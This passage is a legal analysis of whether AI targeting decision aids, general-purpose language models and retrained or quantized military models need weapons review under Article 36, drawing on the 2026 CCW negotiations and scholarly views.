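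That second provision fits AI better than most national rules do because it explicitly covers target identification, the function that a changed model is most likely to disturb. In the case of the launcher that can fire without waiting for an officer, a lawyer who wanted to review the 4-bit copy under the American army's regulation would have to argue that 15 extra false alarms per 1,000 lorries changed the weapon's use or effects. Under the draft, the extra false alarms are by definition a change in target identification, so the lawyer would only have to argue that the change is significant.

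However, the provision covers only autonomous weapons, so it excludes a program that leaves the choice to an officer. Also, states are to review new systems against international law as a whole, but modified ones only against humanitarian law. In September, a representative speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed using "international law" in both places. Without that change, a reviewer could check a retrained model against the rules on attacks but not against human rights law, even though the first review had covered it.

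Under a separate clause, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would not restrict the most common kind of change, an engineer fine-tuning a model between missions, because that is human intervention. Any restriction on such changes would have to come from the provision on modifications.

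### Significant, substantial or material

Much of the argument over the modification clause was about the word "significant". At an informal consultation in January 2026, a few participants pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after changes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for "significant" to be deleted because it invited "unnecessarily permissive interpretations".

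By September the draft used the phrase "substantial impact" instead. Mexico said it shared the concerns of Belgium and others about the word "substantial", while the United Kingdom and Mozambique preferred "material". None of the speakers in that session explained how large a change each adjective would let through, so choosing between them would have done little to help an engineer decide whether a change needed review. Deleting the adjective, as the campaigners wanted, would have required a review of every modification with any impact on target identification. That would remove the temptation to call a change minor, but the time lawyers would spend reviewing a routine patch would be hard to justify.

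Other delegations wanted to remove the clause, or to merge it with the one on new weapons because they thought the two were equivalent. Ukraine's delegate disagreed, saying that the clause on new weapons concerns new systems, while this one concerns existing systems and is an important safeguard against misuse. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. Their position is stronger on the merits. Article 36 does not mention modifications, so a state that wanted to avoid a second review could argue that a retrained weapon is still the weapon it already had. A separate clause rules out that argument, which a merged one might allow.

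The delegates also argued over whether to require states to conduct reviews or only encourage them. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. Participants in the January consultation objected that this turned a duty into a recommendation. Under the September draft, states "must" conduct reviews, but in accordance with each state's obligations under international law. This restates the duty that parties to Additional Protocol I already have, and it may add nothing for other states, because it only requires what some other rule requires.

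Ukraine's delegate called weapons review an "emerging standard of international law" that the text could help develop, regardless of which states had joined the Protocol. The case for a customary duty would become stronger if many states outside the Protocol came to accept the "must" as binding on them.

### Testing and record-keeping in the same draft

The delegates also disagreed about testing. The December draft called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon in its operational environment. By September "realistic" had been removed, and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored. The United Kingdom thought simulations should be required only where necessary, since testers may be able to establish performance by other means.

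The Utrecht and Asia-Pacific representative worried about another missing word, "variable". Without it, the representative thought, a state could satisfy the text by testing a weapon in a narrow range of environments that did not reflect its actual use. This could matter for altered models. A 4-bit copy might match the original on clear daytime footage and differ only in dust or at night. A test limited to clear days would then be accurate but of little use to the lawyers, because it would miss those differences.

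There was also a dispute about whether weapons had to be "traceable". The UK's delegate explained that engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested referring to explainability instead. More concretely, the Utrecht and Asia-Pacific representative proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that allow them to review how a weapon functioned. Few of the other proposals would help a reviewer as much for so little effort. If the logs also recorded which version of a model was running, an investigator could tell whether the original or the smaller copy had flagged a particular lorry.

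### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly before, the delegate of Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put on record how Turkey understood the passages containing the word "must", including paragraph 37 on legal reviews. The delegate said these passages reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent that it already has those obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these formulations as settled customary law. Turkey's statement is close to the opposite of what Ukraine had hoped for, and it makes the report poor evidence for a customary duty to review.

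It is less clear what happened to the clause on modified systems. Turkey's statement refers to legal reviews without mentioning modifications. The section on reviews had moved from paragraph 39 to 37, and the chair's draft had lost other paragraphs. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's complaint afterwards that "important paragraphs" had been deleted and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The December wording is therefore good evidence of what states were willing to discuss, but not of what they agreed.

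The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more for decision aids than its paragraph on reviews. The definition covers a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. So a launcher with an autonomous mode counts even if its crew always chooses the targets, and a software update that adds such a mode would bring an ordinary launcher within the definition.

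The lawyer Aurel Sari examines the word "combination" in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts of the definition required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari takes this to mean that the weapon must need them to operate. In Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside the definition, because the battery can fire without the data. Components that only operate together with a weapon could be much more loosely connected to it. In a network of sensors and analytical programs, the part that identifies a target may change from one engagement to the next, and it may be impossible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon.

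Sari concludes that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might have to undergo Article 36 review because it may feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting, though it is unclear whether the delegates intended this. The chair thought the new words meant the same as the old ones and said he had chosen them to avoid misunderstandings. Sari's reading is linguistically plausible, but it draws a large conclusion from a phrase chosen for that purpose, and states that wanted a narrow definition would surely contest it. Even the wide reading covers a decision aid only if the aid can work with a weapon that fires by itself, so it excludes a program that sends every suggestion to an officer and has no autonomous weapon in its network.

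### The November review conference

The report then went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, with a recommendation that states endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

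On 21 November the conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. Russia would not accept "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers the result a failure, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

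States put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The conference set no new rule on legal reviews, so each state still sets its own threshold for reviewing a modified weapon. Any delegation that wants a common threshold will have to raise the issue again in the same expert group, where a single state can block it.

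## Whether a decision aid must be reviewed at all

Lawyers agree that Article 36 covers a missile or an autonomous drone, but they disagree about whether it covers software that proposes a target and leaves the attack to people. Some count such software as a means of warfare. Others limit review to weapons and their parts. A third group puts less weight on labels and would review any function that international law regulates.

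### Target lists as a means of warfare

The wider view uses a definition from McClelland (2003), a British army lawyer whose job was to review all the land equipment of his country's armed forces. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* reads "means" and "methods" together and applies them to any equipment with a "direct impact on the offensive capability" of its owner's forces, even if it is not a weapon. His example is a mine-clearing vehicle, which injures nobody but opens a lane for an attack.

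In the example, people decide whether to send tanks through the lane, just as they decide what to do with a target list. If the vehicle counts, an impact can be "direct" even when a human decision comes in between, so the need for such a decision does not by itself rule out a target list.

McClelland also considered communications systems, which by 2003 were already analysing data as well as carrying it. In his view, a system that analyses target data and provides a "target solution or profile" needs review because it is an integral part of the targeting decision. He would not require review of a system that only passes data along or plots the positions of military units "without altering the nature or content of the data". To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know how the system works and how the army plans to use it.

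Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, later proposed a broader test in *Article 36 Reviews*. They wrote that a surveillance system needs review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Read literally, this would cover even a weather model that officers use to choose a munition, or a terrain map that shows whether a hill would block a missile.

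Buchan relies on this test but concludes that software for mapping terrain, or for navigating military aircraft and ships, is not a means of warfare. This conclusion is sensible, but it does not follow from the test alone. It also requires a condition like McClelland's, that the software must turn data into a target or a judgement about one.

Buchan then applies the test to three Israeli systems (Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?). He concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces and structures, even though officers make the final decisions. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so his argument is about what a party with the same tools would have to review.

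Lavender, which reportedly marks even low-ranking suspects, is the clearest case for review. The software infers that a person belongs to an armed group, which no single phone record or photograph shows. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, also concludes that Gospel and Fire Factory, an Israeli system that helps to plan strikes, warrant review as means of warfare.

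Where's Daddy? is harder to classify. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, it reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target is at a given place. The phone network supplies the position of a phone, which someone else may be carrying, but the software alerts the operator to the presence of a person. Unlike a radio that only passes on a location, the software alters the nature of the data, so even McClelland's narrower test covers it.

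### The argument from methods of warfare

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She objects to the name "weapons review" because it suggests that everything else is exempt. She says the drafters deliberately left the key terms open so that states could not escape the duty by building new kinds of tools or defining them differently.

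Klonowska's best precedent is cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to them, tells states to review "cyber means of warfare", and many states do. Malicious code harms people or property only through a chain of effects, so reviewers have already accepted that something can need review even if it does no direct harm. She leaves out cyber espionage, which only collects information.

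She would apply four criteria to any item that is not a weapon:

- Its use could lead to a breach of international law.
- It forms an integral part of critical military decisions, such as the choice of targets.
- It interprets or filters information and gives people something to act on, instead of simply displaying what a sensor records.
- The state intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

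Her chapter, *Article 36* (2022), gives a slightly different list of four criteria, the last of which is a contribution to "critical offensive capabilities". It calls for a careful legal check of any item that meets all four before the item is deployed.

Klonowska's example is software that compares faces from a drone's camera with photographs of known or suspected terrorists. The recognition software needs review because it identifies people for the operator, while the video feed needs none because it only displays the camera's footage. If the software misidentifies some women more often than men, its recommendations could lead to unlawful attacks even though a person approves each one.

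The first criterion, whether a tool could lead to a breach, is awkward because a review is largely meant to find that out. If officials had to establish the risk beforehand, a vendor that had done little testing could avoid review because it had no bad results to show. The criterion makes sense only as a low threshold, met whenever a wrong answer from the tool could contribute to an unlawful attack.

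Klonowska's chapter suggests that decision aids can be means of warfare. Buchan, however, reads her conclusion about Article 36 as resting on the aids being at least methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC holds a related view, treating aids built into weapon platforms as means and aids that influence how forces use their weapons as methods.

This route is attractive because nobody has to show that a program resembles a piece of equipment. If a headquarters once chose targets from reports read by analysts and now works through a list produced by a machine, its way of fighting has changed. British and German practice gives the argument some support, because both states include military doctrine among the methods they review.

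But McClelland excludes tactics, techniques and procedures from Article 36, and Buchan counts only "structural" uses of a weapon or means as methods. On either view, one brigade's experiment with a target list would not be a method of warfare. Buchan might count an army-wide practice of selecting people through Lavender as a method, but he already counts Lavender itself as a means. So for large targeting systems, the argument that their use is a method of warfare mostly gives a second reason for the same review.

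### Weapons and their integral parts

The narrower view limits review to weapons and their components. The United States takes this position in its rules, but some parties to the Protocol have described their reviews in similar terms. A Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC's law and policy blog described the scope as "all types of such weapons and weapon systems". Denmark's military manual lists weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems.

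The treaty's mention of "means" does not by itself refute this view. Klonowska describes an older reading in which "means and methods" is a single phrase about weapons, with "means" referring to a weapon's design and "method" to its expected use. On that reading, the phrase would not add any class of equipment beyond weapons.

A better argument for the narrow view is that a reviewer would have no rule to check a decision aid against. A review under Article 36 determines whether international law would prohibit using an item. The law prohibits using poison and directing an attack at a school, but it has no rule against consulting a list. The general prohibitions that weapons reviewers traditionally apply concern a weapon's effects, such as unnecessary suffering, and a list has no such effects of its own. The duty to verify a target falls on the people who plan and decide on the attack, and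 Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Supporters can therefore argue that excluding decision aids leaves no gap in the law, because every attack must still satisfy the same rules.

They can also point to the workload a broad definition would create. An artillery battery shoots badly without a map and receives no orders without a radio, so in ordinary language the map and radio both have a direct impact on its offensive capability. McClelland notes that military buyers acquire everything "from beds to sophisticated weaponry", and review offices are small. If every useful object were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review route planners and would have less time for munitions.

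McClelland's distinction settles the question for most maps and radios, which display or carry data. Spreadsheets are harder to classify. A blank one is office software, but an intelligence officer could write a formula in it that scores and ranks suspects, creating a crude version of Lavender. To be consistent, a state that reviews Lavender must review that workbook too. Many officers would find this absurd, although a lawyer could probably finish the review in an afternoon.

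Anyone who holds the narrow view still has to decide which software belongs to a weapon. The usual test is whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon. In their 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland applied the test to a targeting sensor that a state acquires and installs as part of a missile system, or as "a critical component" of it. Lawyers must consider that sensor when reviewing the missile.

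Buchan applies the same test to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. Iron Dome identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether each will hit a populated area, and calculates when it can safely intercept them, given the falling debris. It then determines whether to engage, and it can redirect its interceptor in flight if the incoming missile changes course. Buchan treats all of this as one weapon system because the process runs from identification to engagement without interruption.

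*JUSTICE* acknowledges in a footnote that someone might question whether a defensive tool such as Iron Dome needs review. That doubt is weak for Iron Dome, because the Protocol defines attacks to include violence in defence. It is stronger for a program that only predicts where enemy shells will land, because McClelland's definition of means of warfare refers to offensive capability.

People make decisions at several points between Lavender's output and any attack, from the analysts who check each name to the planners who choose the weapon. The same name could lead to an air strike or to no attack. By the standard applied to Iron Dome, Lavender is therefore not part of any weapon.

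However, Buchan also describes integral components as those "critical to enabling an attack". Lavender could meet that standard if the air force would not otherwise have known whom to strike. The test therefore has a strict version, which requires an unbroken chain, and a loose one, which requires the attack to depend on the tool. The loose version would cover many of the tools that the narrow view is meant to exclude, so a state that wants a narrow scope needs the strict one.

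Buchan calls the question "rather academic" because software that fails the test will probably need review as a means of warfare anyway. That is true for states that accept his reading of "means", but the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so there the test determines whether the software must be reviewed.

### What the human decision changes

Under the strict test, a weapon system ends where a person makes a decision. Blanchard and Bruun, who also work at SIPRI, examine how much difference that person makes by comparing decision aids with autonomous weapons in each phase of targeting. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

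Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision aids can contribute to all four. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought that using AI to set overall goals was still mostly an aspiration, but software had reportedly already been used in the second phase to propose and rank targets.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, while a decision aid's mistake does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. This is the best factual reason for treating the two differently, and it suggests that reviewers of a decision aid should concentrate on whether its users can challenge or disregard its output.

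But the human check can become very weak. Speed leaves officers less time to look for further information, and automation bias makes them less inclined to do so. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations turns a decision aid into a de facto autonomous weapon. They cite Gospel as a system that could come to be used this way. A human formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly designed to make recommendations rapidly, with little to slow the move from recommendation to attack.

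The American Patriot air-defence system uses the same launcher, radar and missiles in two modes, so examining the equipment alone may reveal little about the human role. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it alone. Patriot needs a review in either mode because it is a weapon, but the comparison shows a problem with applying the strict test to software at a headquarters. Under that test, the program stays outside the weapon because the chain contains a human decision, whether an officer spends twenty minutes on a name or two seconds. The test therefore disregards the time available and the officer's authority to refuse, which a lawyer would want to know about.

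Blanchard and Bruun consider it clear that autonomous weapons need Article 36 review but less clear how far decision aids do, and they note that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically. For parties to the Protocol, the wider reading still seems better because it gives "means" a meaning of its own and covers software whose errors can cause a lawful weapon to hit the wrong house. But with so little settled practice, a party that does not review its decision aids is not clearly in breach.

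### Reviewing what the software does

In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, set out an approach that depends less on these definitions. A traditional review does not normally examine distinction, proportionality or precautions, because these depend on how commanders use the weapon in particular circumstances.

Copeland argues that this leaves out the main risk when software performs part of the targeting. He proposes an additional "functional" step, in which lawyers identify the functions that the targeting rules regulate and check whether the software can perform them lawfully. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) also concludes that reviews of AI systems used for targeting must assess compliance with targeting law.

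Copeland wrote about autonomous weapons, but lawyers could apply the same step to a program that lists rocket launchers. They would begin with the rules that govern the program's function, here distinction and the duty to verify targets, and determine what standard of compliance those rules require. They would then obtain the program's performance data and have testers run the program through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, because it might perform lawfully in open desert but not in a crowded town. Finally, they would work out how much human control the program needs and confirm who is responsible for what.

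This largely answers the objection that a reviewer has nothing to check a list against. No rule prohibits consulting a list, but several rules govern the decision it informs. Testers can measure how often the list would mislead the person making that decision, which a legal adviser who sees one proposed strike at a time cannot easily do.

Australia put the functional step into the third part of its revised review guide and planned in March 2024 to test it over the next 12 to 24 months. Netta Goussac of SIPRI and Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland then extended the idea to military AI in general, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). They propose that states ask whether international law regulates a capability's functions "in any way" and, if so, whether the capability can comply. They warn that an "overly narrow or legalistic approach" to deciding whether a review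 is necessary could make reviews less useful. After all, a state may conduct a review because of Article 36, its general duty to implement humanitarian law, or a requirement in its own law or policy.

The functional approach is hard to fault as advice to a government that wants to avoid unlawful attacks, but it is weaker as an account of what the treaty requires. A ministry that would prefer not to review its targeting software can reply that Article 36 refers to weapons, means and methods. Supporters of the functional approach cannot rebut that reply without McClelland's or Klonowska's arguments.

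The words "in any way" also cover far more than targeting. The Third Geneva Convention regulates the records that states keep on prisoners of war, so a prisoner database performs a regulated function even though nobody would call it a means of warfare. A legal check of that database may be a good idea, since losing track of prisoners breaches the law and harms people. But the smallest review offices would need a way to decide which systems to review first.

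### A navigation aid, a classifier and a language model

The three views can be compared by applying them to three tools: a navigation aid for ships and aircraft, a classifier at a headquarters that lists likely rocket launchers, and a general-purpose language model that staff use for many kinds of work.

| Tool | Means or method of warfare | Weapons and integral parts only | Functional approach |
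|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation aid | No review | No review, unless it guides a weapon | Perhaps a short review, if a rule governs the route |
| Target-listing classifier | Review | No review, unless it is part of a weapon | Review |
| General-purpose language model | Review once staff use it for targeting | No review, unless it is part of a weapon | Review of each regulated use |

The navigation aid is an easy case on the first two views, but the functional approach gives two different answers. Copeland looks only at functions that the targeting rules regulate, so he would leave out an aid that merely plots a course. Goussac and Liivoja would also consider other branches of law, including the law of the sea, which limits what a warship may do in another state's territorial waters. A program that plans routes through those waters performs a function that the law regulates, at least in the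 broad sense of "in any way". It would therefore need review on their approach, though the review could be very short.

The views differ most on the classifier. Both of the wider approaches require a review because the classifier produces something close to McClelland's target solution and performs part of the task of distinction. The narrow view, like the American rules, requires one only if the program forms part of a weapon.

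Whether the language model must be reviewed can change from one day to the next as its use changes, even if the weights, server and licence stay the same. On Monday, a staff officer might ask it to summarise forty reports about traffic over a bridge. On Tuesday, the officer might paste in twelve suspected launcher sites and ask which to strike first.

On the narrow view, the model does not need review on either day. On the other two views, Tuesday's use clearly does. When attackers can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage, the Protocol requires them to choose the attack they expect to endanger civilians least. A model that ranks targets therefore contributes to a decision that the law regulates closely.

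It is less certain that Monday's use requires review. A summary leaves things out, so it alters the content of the data, and McClelland's exemption for systems that pass data along does not cover it. Whether it matters for Article 36 depends on who reads it. A summary that engineers use to plan repairs to the road has nothing to do with targeting, but one that goes to the officers deciding whether to bomb the bridge falls within Boulanin and Verbruggen's test. If the model omitted the one report that mentions families sheltering under the bridge, the omission could do as much harm as a bad ranking, and the officers would be less likely to notice it.

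Some language models are easier to classify than general-purpose ones because their makers declare a military purpose. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose a munition for destroying a target. Lawyers who hold the wider view would know from the advertisement that they had to review the chatbot.

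### A review at the time of purchase

A single decision at purchase about whether a decision aid needs review is unreliable. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal use partly by its "concept of use", McClelland's term for the declared way commanders will employ it. Artillery designers need to settle this early because it affects what they build, but the declared use of a general-purpose model may be as vague as helping staff with paperwork.

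A lawyer who reads that description could reasonably decide that the model is not a means of warfare. The decision would be right for a summary about road repairs and wrong for the list of launchers. Since nobody has modified the model in the meantime, a rule that waits for a technical change would not send it back to the lawyers. (What makes a changed system "new" is a separate dispute.)

The treaty's wording allows for a later review. Article 36 applies to adoption as well as acquisition, and a state could adopt as a means of warfare software that it bought for office use. Buchan reasons similarly about surveillance tools that a state first wanted for policing. The argument from methods is also more useful here than it was for Lavender, because an army that regularly ranks targets with a language model may be using a new method of warfare even if it has had the software for years.

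Lawyers would do better to approve particular uses than to approve the product. They could allow the model to summarise reports for general staff work, but forbid its use for ranking targets, or for preparing summaries for the officers who choose targets, until a further review. Breaches of these limits would be hard to detect. Giving a missile a new role usually involves new plans, training or equipment, but giving a language model one may take a single typed sentence, which no procurement official will see unless the system keeps a record. Buying AI can also be more like buying a service than buying goods, as Goussac and Liivoja point out, so there may be no later delivery to prompt another review.

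Reviewers do not have to foresee every misuse, and a ministry might argue that an officer who asks an AI office assistant to rank targets is misusing it. That argument would be credible if the assistant were deployed in the payroll department, but much less so if it were on the classified network of a headquarters that plans air strikes, where somebody is almost certain to ask it about targets.

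## When a changed system must be reviewed again

A language model can take on a new military role without any technical change. Engineers also sometimes change almost all of a model's parameters while the headquarters keeps using it for the same job. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but it does not say when a modified one becomes new. Some lawyers would require another review only after a material change, meaning one large enough that the system counts as new. Others want legal review to continue for as long as the system is in service.

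### The material-change standard

Buchan favours the material-change standard and gives two examples. In one, a state uses AI software to defend its own networks and then modifies it to "hack back" by pursuing attackers into their networks and engaging them there. The modified software needs a new review. In the other, engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan thinks this does not materially affect what the drone does, so the original review still holds.

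It makes legal sense to review a purely defensive program again when it is changed to enter other networks, but not a drone that is only made lighter. The program's first reviewers may barely have considered the rules on attacks, because it ran only on computers that its owner controlled. Once it enters other networks, it could damage a hospital server that an attacker has hijacked, so lawyers have to consider distinction and proportionality. A lighter drone that carries the same weapon against the same targets raises no new question of that kind.

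Buchan cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which makes a similar distinction for cyber weapons. It calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that do not affect a weapon's operational effects. The manual is influential but binds no state. Twenty legal scholars and practitioners produced its first edition, Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre.

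The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) applies much the same standard to weapons that soldiers alter at the front. It would require a new review if a modification significantly changes a weapon's mission, purpose or "performance parameters". Making a gun more durable would not require one, nor would an artillery shell that modestly increases a howitzer's range. A shell altered to scatter smaller bombs would need a new review because it spreads its effects over an area.

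Ukrainian soldiers have created a harder case by fitting hand grenades with 3D-printed fins and dropping them from commercial drones. The grenade may still be the weapon that lawyers approved, but dropping it from a drone may be a new method of warfare. A lawyer who reviewed only the altered part could miss the change in method.

The material-change standard follows the treaty's wording closely. The four stages named in Article 36 end with a weapon's entry into service, and the duty applies only to what is new. If every patch made a system new, the word "new" would exclude very little.

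The standard also keeps the number of reviews manageable. If every patch needed review, an office responsible for 40 software products, each patched weekly, would have to review 2,080 patches a year. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the American army from 1979 to 2003, knew of "no backlog or delay" caused by the American process, but weapons did not usually change every week in those years.

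However, Buchan's examples are easy because a lawyer can decide both from a description of the change. The description is enough to show that the hack-back software now does something different. But a lighter drone may shake more in the wind, and if its camera then produces blurred pictures, its software could mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. Buchan assumes that the drone works as before. With an AI system, someone would have to test that assumption.

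A system can also need another review even if it has not changed. Buchan argues that a state must review its existing weapons again when its international legal obligations change, whether through a new treaty or developments in customary law. If the talks planned for 2027 and 2028 produce a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, states that join it may have to re-review systems they approved years earlier.

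### Review throughout a system's life

Buchan rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review throughout their life. As examples of that view, Buchan cites Australia's 2024 guide and *The Utility of Weapons Reviews*, a 2023 article on autonomous weapons by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders.

The most specific account of how this could work is Copeland's thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, which divides the process into three stages:

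1. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the people designing the weapon what international law requires of the state that will use it.
2. In the determinative stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict. This stage includes the traditional review.
3. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful while its forces use it.

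Only Copeland's last stage, governance, departs much from the usual practice of reviewing a weapon during development and again before fielding. Copeland describes this stage as monitoring, which need not mean that lawyers write a new opinion after every patch. Buchan's objection is therefore strongest against a duty to repeat the whole review continually, which Copeland does not seem to require.

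Part of the case for monitoring is that legal approval can come with conditions, which Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders regard as a normal result of a review. For example, reviewers might advise against firing artillery or mortars at military targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to those civilians. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) likewise argue that reviews should restrict the use of autonomous weapons in circumstances where the weapons "cannot predictably and reliably comply" with humanitarian law.

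A gun crew can see whether civilians are near the target, but a decision aid's reliability is harder to observe. Suppose lawyers approve the use in towns of an aid that lists rocket launchers, because it made few mistakes in tests on urban footage. If a later version makes twice as many mistakes, the reason for the approval no longer holds, even if every officer follows the approval's conditions. Detecting the increase would require some monitoring.

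In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of AI that make the usual approach to reviews harder to apply. The most important for modified systems is that developers build AI iteratively. An AI system has to change to stay safe and effective, so a state that froze its software to preserve a legal approval might have a more dangerous system as a result. For example, an old model that was not trained to recognize the enemy's new vehicles may confuse them with civilian ones.

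Another feature is doubtful reliability, which is hard to assess when nobody can explain how a model works. Even an engineer who knows exactly what changed in the software may be unable to predict how the system's answers will change.

The other two features are the wide range of military uses for AI and the role of industry. The range of uses brings in branches of law that weapons reviewers seldom dealt with before, such as space law, so a modification that raises no problem under the rules on attacks could raise one under another treaty. Companies often hold the performance data that reviewers need, but contracts and trade secrets can prevent them from sharing it. A ministry that obtained the data when it bought a system may have no right to the data for the next version.

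These are good reasons for a government to keep reviewing AI systems in service, but they do not show that Article 36 requires it. Goussac and Liivoja mostly offer advice on making reviews effective, and they list "new" among the terms that states could read too legalistically. A ministry that wants to do only what the treaty requires can accept everything they say about AI and still wait for a material change before reviewing a system again.

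The legal argument for monitoring is stronger if it rests on both Article 36 and the duty to verify targets, which applies to every attack, however old the equipment is. An officer who relies on a target list may breach that duty if the army could easily have found out that the list had become much less accurate. However, the duty does not specify who should test the software or whether a weapons reviewer should see the results.

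### Changes that nobody makes all at once

The material-change standard works best when reviewers can identify a change to assess. Most of the models discussed so far have weights that stay fixed until an engineer replaces them, but some systems can keep learning from new data in service. Buchan acknowledges that such systems may develop "emergent behaviour" that breaches international law, and that this limits even comprehensive testing before fielding. But he does not explain how reviewers should apply a material-change standard to a system that changes a little every day.

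Ordinary updates can create the same problem. Suppose an aid wrongly lists 20 out of 1,000 civilian lorries as launchers when lawyers approve it. Each monthly update adds one error, which looks trivial because engineers compare each version only with the one before. After 15 months the aid makes 35 errors, but no one has seen a material change.

The remedy is to compare every version with the one the lawyers approved. This fits Buchan's reading of Article 36, since the approved system is the one that is no longer new. But the army would have to keep the old version, or at least its test results, for as long as the approval lasts, and someone would have to make the comparison regularly, which is already a modest form of lifecycle review.

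Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, but monitoring finds faults only after a system is in use. If a state checks its systems every three months, a faulty version installed the day after a check could influence attacks for almost three months. Regular checks can catch gradual decline, but they cannot replace an assessment before a new version goes into use.

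### What lawyers have learned from cyber weapons

Military lawyers already have some experience with software that changes often. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano apply that experience to AI in a December 2025 post, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*. Forces usually build a cyber tool for one operation or target and may have to modify it often as the target's defences change. Vestner and Borgesano conclude that repeated reviews may be necessary, even during active hostilities.

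They would require a new review only when a change is significant. This extends to AI the *Tallinn Manual*'s distinction between significant and minor changes, although they admit that the boundary is hard to define in practice. Their position combines elements of both views, because lawyers would stay involved while the tool is in use. They also think states must apply "higher diligence" to AI systems that can learn, because the results of learning may be unpredictable.

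States often rely on less formal reviews to keep up with the pace of cyber operations. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, an online guide from the CCDCOE (the NATO centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*), records that most of the manual's experts thought the advice of a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could be enough. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning could be a model for AI.

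The comparison with intrusion tools is useful, but the effects of a change to an AI model are harder to predict. A programmer who changes ten lines of an intrusion tool can usually read them and tell the lawyer what they do, for example that the tool will now also copy itself to backup servers. The lawyer can then judge the change in an afternoon. An engineer who converts a model to 4-bit precision can describe the conversion just as exactly, but the lawyer cannot learn from that description which vehicles the model will now misidentify, and needs test results before judging the change.

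Vestner and Borgesano consider tests important and suggest using laboratories like the "cyber ranges" where forces practise, but they warn that realistic simulation is very difficult for both kinds of software. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) also concludes that states must deal with the unpredictability of AI through verification and validation, which are technical checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

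### Who must show that a change is unimportant

The two views overlap. Buchan accepts a new review after an important change, and Copeland's three stages do not imply that lawyers should write a new opinion because a drone has been made lighter. In practice, they disagree about who has to show that a change is unimportant, and whether they must do so before the changed system goes into use.

Under the material-change standard, an approval normally stays in force until someone identifies a material change. Suppose an engineer quantizes a targeting model and a brigade starts using the copy the next day. If the engineer sees the copy as the same model in a smaller file, nobody tells the lawyers and the original approval appears to cover it, so the engineer has in effect made a legal decision without knowing it.

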